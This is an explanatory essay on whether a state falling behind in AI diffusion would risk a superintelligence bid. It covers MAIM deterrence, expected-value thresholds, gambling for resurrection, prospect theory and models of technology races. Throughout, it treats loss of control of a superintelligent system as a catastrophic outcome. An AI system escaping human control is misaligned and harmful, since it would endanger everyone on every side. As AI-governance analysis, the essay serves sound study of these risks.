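# Would a State That Is Losing the AI Competition Gamble on Superintelligence?

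## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Some strategists argue that the great powers, above all the United States and China, should refrain from racing to build it, because the winner might dominate all other states, or a failed attempt might release a system that no one controls. They expect these powers to keep competing, but propose that they compete over who makes the best use of AI in the economy and the armed forces. However, a state that saw itself falling behind year after year might come to want to abandon this restraint and risk trying to build superintelligence to overtake its rival.

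The problem is still hypothetical. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to actors with American ties. They also take Washington's repeated loosening of export controls on advanced chips as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. Yet they think China may feel that it has to race if the story becomes widely accepted. The worry is therefore about what a state would want to do under an arrangement that the great powers have not made, and it matters most to people who want them to make it.

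### Inventing AI and using it

The most capable AI systems that exist at a given time form the frontier. AI diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across a country's economy and armed forces. A country can do well at one and badly at the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper behind the proposal to redirect the rivalry, make the point with the tank. Britain introduced it, but Germany adopted it systematically, and the advantage went to the better user. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.)

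Much of the debate in Washington is only about the most advanced AI. National security officials tend to picture a sprint that ends when the first country reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a paper from the American policy research institute RAND, rejects this picture in favour of an "AI diffusion marathon", in which no single invention decides the result and a country's position depends on how widely its firms, offices and army units use AI.

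The leader is the state that is ahead and the laggard is the state that is behind, but a state can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. One state may trail in diffusion while its laboratories work at the frontier, and another may adopt foreign models skilfully but train none of its own. Since the proposal leaves diffusion open to competition, the worry starts with a laggard in diffusion. Such a state might be tempted to make a superintelligence bid, a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence before its rivals in order to gain a decisive advantage. It could make a serious bid only if it were not also far behind at the frontier.

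### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a strategy with three parts, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes. Deterrence is meant to keep states from bidding for dominance. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smuggling, developers would build in safeguards against misuse, and both would guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) like classified information. Competitiveness covers what a state does to grow stronger through AI, including adopting AI-enhanced weapons and command systems, building domestic chip factories to soften the shock of an invasion of Taiwan, setting legal rules for AI agents, and limiting the political damage from automation.

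The deterrent part is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it might gain a strategic monopoly, with enough power to dictate terms to all other states, including nuclear powers. If it loses control of the system, the harm may reach every state. Because rivals could suffer either way, they have reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by strikes on datacentres. A state that foresees this should be deterred from starting. The name echoes the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disruption before the dangerous system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*,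 most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy and engineer their own successors. Critics doubt that the threats would work, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only to hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a regime that they can verify.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers can channel their rivalry into competitiveness in chip production and drone manufacturing. They contrast this with a more aggressive course, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, put forward in 2024. As Rendall and colleagues recount, the commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. A rival could hardly ignore such a programme. The proposal to compete in chips and drones rests on the assumption that a rival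 could tolerate a competitor that makes more chips or cheaper drones, since such gains come gradually and leave time to respond.

### Is the outlet safe?

*Superintelligence Strategy* also makes a claim that is hard to reconcile with this assumption. Its chapter on deterrence opens by stating that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues need this claim to explain why a state would risk sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival. But if one state clearly wins a contest in competitiveness, another is left with a large disadvantage. An appendix even lists measures of competitiveness under the aim of improving a state's power relative to other states, and two rivals cannot both gain power relative to each other.

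A defender of the strategy can reply that superpowers refuse to accept only a very particular kind of disadvantage. Hendrycks and Khoja write that many ordinary gaps in military capability are "costly but bearable", while a state with sole access to superintelligence would probably be able to dominate its rivals completely. On this reading, the loser of the drone competition has a grievance but no reason to risk its existence to reverse the result.

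The reply removes the outright contradiction, but it still requires that a gap in diffusion stay bearable and that the laggard believe it will. Chips complicate this because they go into both everyday applications and the datacentres where companies train frontier models. The state that wins the competition in chip production therefore also gains a main ingredient of a superintelligence bid, and its rival would have to rely partly on the winner's word that it won't make one. Hendrycks and Khoja give little weight to such promises. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

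How fast the gap grows also matters. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. If anything like that happened, a lead of a year or two in adoption could produce a difference in wealth and arms that earlier industrial leads took decades to produce. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much. If so, this friction slows the leader too and makes second place much easier to tolerate. If the sceptics are wrong, MAIM has to hold during the years in which the gap opens.

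A laggard might not be able to tell which kind of gap it faced. Intelligence services can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to measure. They note that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. What the leader regards as commercial success may look to the laggard like the beginning of a decisive advantage. Political rhetoric such as Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, does not help, because it suggests that coming second would be hard to tolerate.

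### What a laggard can do

A state that is losing has broadly three options. It can accept second place and try to catch up slowly, sabotage or attack the leader, or make its own bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine states facing a similar choice, weighing sabotage and attacks on datacentres against cooperation or an effort to outpace their rivals.

Second place means whatever a state can expect if it makes no bid and accepts being behind. This need not be a bad position, because states can buy, copy or steal much of what a leader develops. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any technological advantage short-lived. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) judges the long competition by net benefits, meaning what a country gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.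 He argues that a nation could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead afterwards, even with modest advantages in resilience and risk management.

This is more encouraging for a state that trails in developing frontier AI than for one that trails in adopting it. Germany could make up for not having invented the tank by using it better. A state that already uses AI less well than its rival cannot recover in the same way. It would have to learn to adopt AI faster, or the leader would have to suffer accidents bad enough to undo its gains. Jackson's argument allows for such accidents, since wide adoption exposes a country to more of the failures he has in mind.

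Sabotage and attack range from covert interference with a training run to preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a weak competitor such as Russia might prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece that makes the case for MAIM to a general audience, says Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining the technology first and predicts that he would not stand idly by while the United States approached a monopoly on power.

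Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they allow that a state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI systems rapidly produce better AI systems. A crisis over AI could also turn into war in Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, even if neither side had planned a preventive war.

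In most of these scenarios the leader is close to superintelligence, but under the channelling proposal it may be far from it. It may be winning while keeping to the arrangement, with a lead spread across thousands of factories, offices and military units. A laggard would then have no single project to sabotage and no violation to cite. It could still strike the datacentres that run everyday AI services, but that would be an attack on another country's economy and would risk war.

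A state that is losing the AI competition might be able to reverse the result by building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop weapons that give it stunning advantages on the battlefield. A breakthrough of that size would appeal to a state behind in diffusion because it might make years of poor adoption irrelevant. But the attempt risks loss of control, which would endanger that state along with everyone else.

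The appeal of a bid for superintelligence depends heavily on what a government expects to gain from it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believed this might accept great danger, which it would otherwise have little reason to do. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept such danger if they faced a choice to "risk omnicide or lose", where omnicide means the death of everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which presents a formal model of two states, likewise includes a case in which both race because they fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe.

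A laggard that shared this belief could also move faster by spending less on safety. Rendall and colleagues warn that those willing to disregard safety may reach superintelligence first. They suggest that automated nuclear launch decisions might similarly tempt weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. The parallel is loose, because an automated launch system protects a deterrent the state already has, while a bid for superintelligence seeks an advantage it lacks.

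The central question is whether a losing state would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept second place. The answer depends partly on whether the state could avoid defeat through sabotage instead. If the threat comes from one large project in a rival's datacentres, a government that can disrupt that project has less need to rush its own. Sabotage short of war is much less useful against a rival that is winning by putting AI to wide use, and the state is then closer to having only two options, second place or the gamble.

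## When is a gamble worth more than losing slowly?

A state that cannot avoid defeat by sabotaging its rival has to compare second place, which it can roughly foresee, with a bid for superintelligence that might end very well or very badly. The standard method in decision theory is to compare the expected value of each option. For each option, the state scores how much it wants each possible outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the higher total. The calculation below covers a single state and ignores the rival's reaction, which models of technology races take into account.

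### The rule for bidding

A superintelligence bid can end in three ways. The state may build superintelligence and keep control of it, which scores 1. It may lose control, which scores 0. Or the project may fail harmlessly, because the researchers hit a dead end or the money runs out, and the state returns to second place somewhat poorer than before. Second place is worth A and a harmless failure is worth F. If s is the probability of success and x the probability of loss of control, a harmless failure has the remaining probability, 1 − s − x. The state should bid if

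s + (1 − s − x)F > A

Loss of control scores 0, so it has no term in the formula. A higher x still lowers the bid's value because it leaves less probability for the better outcomes.

The scores describe preferences, so A is the chance of controlled superintelligence at which a government is indifferent between second place and a lottery whose only other outcome is loss of control. A government with a very grim view of second place might have A = 0.20, and would accept the lottery if the chance of loss of control were below 80 per cent. A government for which A = 0.90 would refuse unless that chance were below 10 per cent.

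Suppose a laggard has s = 0.10 and x = 0.20, and a failed bid leaves it 0.05 worse off than accepting second place, so that F = A − 0.05. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. If second place is worth A = 0.60, the bid is worth 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.485, and the state should accept second place. At A = 0.30 the bid is worth 0.275, which is slightly too little. At A = 0.20 it is worth 0.205, and the state should gamble. The choice changes near A = 0.217. The bid loses value as A falls, because a state that fails harmlessly ends up in second place anyway, but it loses value more slowly than second place does.

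If c stands for the cost of a failed bid, the flip point is

A* = c + (s − c)/(s + x)

When failure carries no penalty, the flip point reduces to s/(s + x), the probability of success given that the bid changes anything. In the example that would be 0.333, and the penalty for failure lowers it to 0.217. The table gives the flip point for other values of s and x, with c still at 0.05. The state should bid if it values second place at less than the number in the cell.

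| Chance of success | x = 0.05 | x = 0.20 | x = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| s = 0.10 | 0.383 | 0.217 | 0.150 |
| s = 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.425 | 0.300 |
| s = 0.30 | 0.764 | 0.550 | 0.407 |

In the top row, where A = 0.05, the risk of losing control makes no difference because a harmless failure and a loss of control are both worth 0.

The table also shows the main objection to using expected value to decide whether to gamble. With x at 0.20, a government that cannot tell a 5 per cent chance of success from 10 per cent cannot tell whether its flip point is 0.050 or 0.217. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there is no record of past attempts from which to estimate s or x, and officials who want a bid can easily choose estimates that support one.

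### What falling behind changes

Falling further behind strengthens a state's case for gambling by lowering A, but it can also weaken that case by lowering s, the chance of success. Suppose A drops from 0.60 to 0.30 while x stays at 0.20. If the state's laboratories still give it a 20 per cent chance of success, its flip point is 0.425. A is now below that, so the state should make a bid that it should have declined before. If the decline has also cut its chance of success to 10 per cent, the flip point is 0.217, which is below A, and the state should still accept second place.

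Being behind is therefore not enough reason to gamble. The state with the most reason to gamble is one that expects second place to be very bad but whose laboratories remain close to the frontier. A state that trails badly in both diffusion and frontier research may be desperate, but it has little to gain from a bid for superintelligence. Restricting chip exports can weaken a rival's reason to gamble by lowering its chance of success, but it may also strengthen that reason by slowing the rival's everyday use of AI, which would make second place worse.

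A state with a low A should also accept more risk in how it runs its bid. Suppose skipping safety tests would raise both its chance of success and its risk of losing control. If both increases come out of the chance of harmless failure, each extra percentage point of success raises the bid's expected value in proportion to 1 − F, and each extra point of loss of control lowers it in proportion to F. At A = 0.60, F is 0.55, and the state should accept at most 0.8 points of extra risk for each point of success. At A = 0.20, F is 0.15, and it should accept up to 5.7 points. Rendall and colleagues' warning that those who disregard safety may reach superintelligence first thus applies most strongly to states that expect little from second place.

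The formula also assumes the state must gamble now or never. A state that could bid next year at the same odds would often do well to wait, because it would learn more about second place and the risk of losing control. But if it expects s to fall as its rival pulls ahead, it may have to choose before it knows whether its fears are justified.

### Is defeat as bad as extinction?

If A is lower than s, the state should bid no matter how high x is, because the chance of success alone is worth more than second place. In the extreme case, a government considers a rival's victory as bad as extinction and believes second place is certain to end in that victory. A is then 0, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success would justify a bid even if it would otherwise end in loss of control.

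Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who believe they must "risk omnicide or lose" may reason in nearly this way. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. In an AI race, they suggest, officials who found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could similarly tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control. If several powers took the gamble, the result would be "global Russian roulette". If two powers made independent bids, each with a 20 per cent risk of losing control, there would be a 36 per cent risk that at least one of them lost control.

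They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere. In their account, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations suggested that the real risk was lower, and the test went ahead. An official who accepted a 10 per cent risk would be accepting more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

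The comparison is a little unfair to the official. Hendrycks and colleagues say the scientists faced this question after the defeat of Nazi Germany, when they no longer had to fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A state that can live well without a bid has no reason to accept much risk. In the worked example, with a 10 per cent chance of success and A at 0.60, the state should not bid even if x were zero, because the probable harm from a failed project outweighs the small chance of success. At A = 0.30 it should tolerate a risk of up to 10 per cent, and at A = 0.20 up to 23 per cent. Officials could therefore accept a double-digit risk without equating defeat with extinction, if they thought second place was bad enough. They could also accept it if they were very confident of success. With a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of loss of control, a bid makes sense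 for any A below 0.90.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence might overpower its rivals as completely as the Conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Even such a defeat is better than extinction. The conquest killed a great many people and destroyed the Aztec state, but people who speak the Aztecs' language still live in Mexico, whereas a loss of control could leave no survivors on any side. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed laggard in that position might lose allies, markets and influence, but it could still deter an invasion, so it would be hard to justify scoring that outcome near zero.

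Second place also differs from a rival's victory, because the leader may never build superintelligence. Suppose that ordinary second place, in which the leader is richer and better armed, is worth 0.60 and a rival's strategic monopoly is worth 0. A is then the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities. For A to fall to 0.217, the state would have to put the chance of the rival's monopoly at about 64 per cent. With these numbers, even a government that feared its rival's victory as much as extinction should gamble only if it thought that victory more likely than not. The state would also have to count the risk of an accident abroad, since a rival that lost control of its own system would leave it with 0 as well.

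The risk of losing control of the technology gives a state a further reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is highly likely, and the default outcome, if people start a full-throttle intelligence recursion. A state that agreed might put x at 0.70, and with s at 0.10 it would bid only if A were below about 0.11. A state that thought the danger exaggerated and put x at 0.05 would bid at any A below 0.38. Better evidence about the risk could therefore change some governments' minds, but it would make no difference to one that put A at 0.

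### When the ruler's stake differs from the country's

A state that bids because s + (1 − s − x)F exceeds A is acting rationally by its own preferences. The bid may still be terrible for the rest of the world, since the formula leaves out the harm that a loss of control would do to other countries. But a state may also bid when A is the higher value. Its decision-makers may have private interests that differ from the country's, or they may take risks to avoid a loss that they would never take for a gain. Debates about desperate states often fail to distinguish these motives.

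Political scientists call the private motive gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse it as a problem between the public and a head of government who knows more than the public about a foreign intervention. The public cannot judge whether the intervention was sensible when it began, so it keeps or removes the head of government based on the result. This deters reckless wars, but it also gives a head of government who is losing a reason to continue a war that a well-informed public would end. Stopping would mean certain removal from office, while fighting on leaves some chance of a better result.

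The same could happen with a superintelligence bid. Suppose that second place is worth 0.60 to the country, but the ruler would lose office either by accepting it or by bidding and failing harmlessly. Bidding then gives the ruler a 10 per cent chance of staying in office, and not bidding gives none. A ruler who cares only about office should bid, even though the gamble is worth only 0.485 to the country.

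In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) argue that a losing ruler can have reason to gamble even when the public is fully informed. In their model, a ruler cares only about staying in office and needs the support of more than half of a group of backers. Each backer's probability of support rises steadily with the outcome of the conflict, but the ruler's chance of a majority stays close to zero while the outcome is poor, climbs steeply around the point where half the backers are satisfied, and then levels off. With 200 backers, a ruler heading for an outcome of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 has about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. An even bet between 0.30 and 0.50 has the same average outcome for the country but raises the ruler's chance to about 25 per cent. The backers would do better if they could commit to keeping a ruler who starts from a bad position, but once the bad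 outcome arrives they have no reason to honour that promise.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Germany's rulers had become pessimistic about the war and knew that the campaign would probably bring in the United States. They had refused to share power with the working class, so they needed territory and reparations to reward workers for their sacrifices. They feared that a peace without such gains would bring a revolution in which they would lose their privileges and perhaps their lives. British politicians had less at stake personally because they were willing to extend the vote. The case fits the model well, but Goemans and Fey offer it as a demonstration. They concede that the model is hard to test statistically because nobody can directly observe what rulers expected or wanted.

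Defeat threatens some rulers more than others. Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) defines mixed regimes as those in which several groups compete for power but exclude much of the population from it. In *Fighting for Survival* (2000), he compares them with democracies and dictatorships and finds that only the rulers of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and also suffer exile, imprisonment or death whether they lose a war moderately or disastrously. Because accepting a moderate defeat would not spare them, they fight on, and their losing wars last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides. *War and Punishment* argues that democracies and autocracies both prefer to leave a losing war quickly, democracies to appease the public and autocracies for fear that internal enemies will overthrow them. If this pattern carried over to AI, it would be mildly reassuring, since the United States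 is a democracy and China is closer to a dictatorship than to a mixed regime.

Gambling for resurrection is rational for the ruler, though often bad for the country. The main objection to it as an explanation is that rulers have other ways to survive defeat. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) find that interstate wars that end in defeat are shorter when governments replace their foreign ministers. This suggests that a ruler can use a change of minister to concede, although they do not test whether the ruler then escapes punishment. According to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, a war's effect on a ruler's survival in office also depends partly on whether people hold the ruler responsible for entering it. Prorok (2013) similarly expects that in civil wars, the leaders who gamble will be those whom people blame for the war. A ruler who inherited a weak position in AI could blame previous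 governments and would have less reason to gamble.

A slow defeat in AI also gives a ruler less reason to gamble than a lost war does. Wars usually end with a settlement that somebody has to sign, whereas a country can fall behind in diffusion for decades while each government leaves the problem to the next. Losing control of a superintelligence might kill the ruler along with everyone else. For a politician who can expect a comfortable retirement, that is far worse than losing office. The private motive to gamble is strongest for a ruler who expects to face prison or execution soon because of a national humiliation.

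### Gambling to avoid a loss

Officials with no private stake might still gamble because of how people respond to losses. *Winning the War of Words* recounts that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory in response to the shortcomings of rational choice theory. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often their present position, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

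*Prospect Theory in International Relations* describes a typical experiment, taken from the political scientist Jack Levy. In it, 80 per cent of respondents preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the same sums are losses, most people prefer an 80 per cent chance of losing $4,000 to a sure loss of $3,000, although the gamble loses them $3,200 on average.

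People switch to gambling when they are losing because each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Losing $4,000 feels less than a third worse than losing $3,000, so they will risk the larger loss for a chance of losing nothing. This switch is often put down to loss aversion, which means only that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. By itself, loss aversion would make a state wary of a bid that could leave it even worse off.

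Much then depends on what a government compares second place with. If it is long used to second place, a bid looks like a gamble for a gain, and it will tend not to make one. If it remembers being first, second place looks like a certain loss and a bid like a chance to avoid it. Two governments with the same prospects could therefore choose differently. On the standard view this is irrational, because the preference changes with the reference point while the outcomes stay the same. Goemans and Fey's rulers also seek risk when things are going badly and avoid it when things are going well, but because of the rules for keeping office. It may be very hard for outsiders to tell which motive is at work, and either could explain the German decision of 1917.

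Levy and Rose McDermott helped bring prospect theory into the study of foreign policy. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* provides some statistical evidence from 100 disputes that the United States began under Section 301, a provision of American trade law against unfair foreign practices. American policymakers were more resolute when trying to prevent a loss than when seeking a new gain. This supports the idea that losses weigh heavily with governments, but holding firm in a trade dispute is much less drastic than accepting a risk of extinction.

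The main objection is that laboratory findings may not apply to governments. Levy himself saw serious problems in testing the theory in world politics, where researchers cannot set the reference point or the odds as they can in an experiment. In the 1997 article that Wikisum's *Levy* summarizes, he also says the theory lacks a link between individual and collective choices. A superintelligence bid would involve many officials over several years, and they may not share a reference point. Some might have grown used to second place while others still compared the country's position with the time when it led.

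## What do models of technology races say about the side that is behind?

In a race, what a state can expect from waiting depends on what its rival does in the meantime, and the rival faces the same problem. The comparison between second place and a gamble leaves this out because it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Game theorists account for it by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only its own. Several have modelled races for dangerous technology, and they disagree about the side that is behind. In one model it skimps on safety only if it is fairly close behind, while in another it becomes harder to restrain the further it falls behind. Much of this disagreement results from a few different assumptions about how disasters happen and what a state can expect if it waits.

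These models describe a side that is behind in developing the dangerous technology itself, so they apply less well to a state that is behind only in diffusion.

### When a laggard cuts corners

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states will deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. Their paper addresses the choice of a state that is behind more directly than the other models do. It comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and they mark the full draft as preliminary.

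In one model, two states compete for a decisive strategic advantage. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which its rival can see, and the same fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. At level 2, for example, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning, but at a greater risk of a disaster from which both states would suffer. A deployment can also fail without causing a disaster, in which case the race continues. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without any risk, so a state at a lower level may benefit from waiting.

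The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Here e is enmity, measured as how much worse a state finds its rival's victory than its own. On the scale used for the single state's decision, where loss of control scored 0 and controlled superintelligence scored 1, a rival's victory would score 1 − e. Stafford and colleagues assume that e is less than 1, which excludes governments that consider defeat as bad as disaster.

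A simplified case shows why both enmity and capability matter. Suppose winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth minus the state's enmity towards its rival. A state that is behind is certain to lose if it waits. Each time it deploys its inferior version of the technology, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it keeps trying until one or the other happens, it wins 60 per cent of the time and causes a disaster 40 per cent of the time, for an expected payoff of −0.4. A state with enmity of 0.3 would rather lose, while one with enmity of 0.6 should gamble. But if each attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, the gamble would end in disaster 80 per cent of the time, and even the second state should give up.

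The full model also allows for the laggard catching up and for a disaster caused by the leader, but the result is similar. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard cuts corners when enmity is high and it is close enough to the leader in capability. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. They compare this to the end of a running race, where runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they have a good chance of being caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. A runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, but only by cutting corners.

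Catching up can make a race either safer or more dangerous. A capable and hostile laggard becomes more careful when it draws level, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. A laggard that had been holding back may start to deploy the technology once it draws level, which raises the risk. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders might want to help one side or the other, but they think reducing enmity may be better, because in their model more enmity never makes a race safer. They think Russia might trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, but they doubt that Britain would.

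A reckless laggard can make the leader reckless too. Winning ends the race, so a leader that expects the laggard to cause a disaster has a reason to deploy early, before the laggard does. In one of the numerical examples, by contrast, the leader stops deploying altogether once it expects both sides to be cautious if the laggard catches up, because losing its lead would then do it less harm.

When the model has several equilibria, these results describe the safest one. Real rivals may fail to coordinate on it, in which case the danger would be greater than the results suggest.

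### Why a safer technology can make the race more dangerous

In Stafford and colleagues' model, research that makes the most powerful version of a technology safer can raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. In their example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. If the most powerful version available to a state has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is between about 17 and 20 per cent, they would use the most powerful version if they drew level. Below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. Reducing the risk from 25 to 15 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version immediately instead of holding back.

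Economists call this risk compensation, meaning people take more chances when each one is less dangerous. Once both states are already deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because neither state can respond by deploying something more powerful. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when enmity is high. In the corresponding example with enmity at 0.6, states tolerate a higher risk per deployment before they hold back.

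A partial advance in controlling AI could therefore make a superintelligence bid worthwhile for a state that is behind. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or focus on making less powerful systems safer so that states choose those instead. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

The model has one serious limitation when applied to a state that is losing in diffusion. Payoffs arrive only when the race ends, so a state loses nothing by waiting as long as its rival also waits. But a state that is losing the contest over everyday AI loses ground every year that nobody builds superintelligence, which is a reason to hurry that the model leaves out. In the model, if that state is level with its rival at the frontier, it has a reason to be patient, since it may reach the safe version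 first. Adding the losses from delay would presumably make it less patient, though how much less would depend on how fast it was declining.

### Does a wider gap make the laggard more dangerous?

Many theorists expect rivals to cut the most corners when they are level, since a small gain in speed could then decide the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes this view, citing the earliest formal model of such a race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024). Stafford and colleagues conclude the opposite for races in which enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

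The models differ partly in how a laggard can speed up. In Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999), it spends more as it falls further behind. Stafford and colleagues' laggard cannot do this, because knowledge grows at a fixed rate and effort costs nothing. It can win sooner only by deploying something it does not yet understand. A state that can catch up by spending more has less need to gamble, so a model without spending probably exaggerates how often a laggard has to choose between recklessness and defeat. Stafford and colleagues reply that great powers may find it hard to move large parts of their economies into a research race.

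Research on patent races, which Stafford and colleagues also discuss, often finds that a large gap discourages the firm that is behind. This makes sense for a firm, which can put its money into another product. A state that drops out of a military race also saves money, but it still has to live with a stronger rival. How much a large gap discourages a state should therefore depend on how much it fears that rival.

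The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* produces a laggard that behaves quite differently from either a discouraged firm or Stafford and colleagues' runner. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, defeat is worth 0. Catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be larger than 1. If the leader pauses, the laggard should also pause when

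C ≥ (W/r)(1 − exp(−r/σ))P − 1

Here r is the risk of catastrophe from racing, W is the size of the winner's advantage, σ measures technological uncertainty, and P is the leader's chance of winning if both states pause. P rises as the laggard falls further behind, so the laggard must fear catastrophe more before it will pause.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its cases, a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. The middle column gives the level of harm from a catastrophe above which the laggard will pause if the leader does. The right-hand column gives the level above which the leader will pause even if the laggard races.

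| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Laggard joins a pause if C exceeds | Leader pauses alone if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 4.1 | any value |

When the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, there is a wide range, from 1.0 to 3.7, in which it pauses while the laggard races. The paper calls this outcome "Subversion". The leader is confident of winning and wants to do so safely, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. With these values, this can happen only if the leader's chance of winning is above about 79 per cent. In a closer race, any fear of catastrophe strong enough to make the leader pause on its own would make the laggard pause too.

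In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, even a nearly hopeless laggard races, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a hopeless laggard gives up. The models differ over who can cause a disaster. In the first, a reckless state causes a catastrophe only if it wins. A laggard with a 1 per cent chance of winning can raise it to about 4 per cent by racing, and its risk of causing a catastrophe is then only about 0.6 per cent. Racing also costs no money in this model, so the laggard has little to lose. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard's deployment can cause a disaster even if it has almost no chance of winning, so a hopeless attempt brings danger with almost no prospect of gain.

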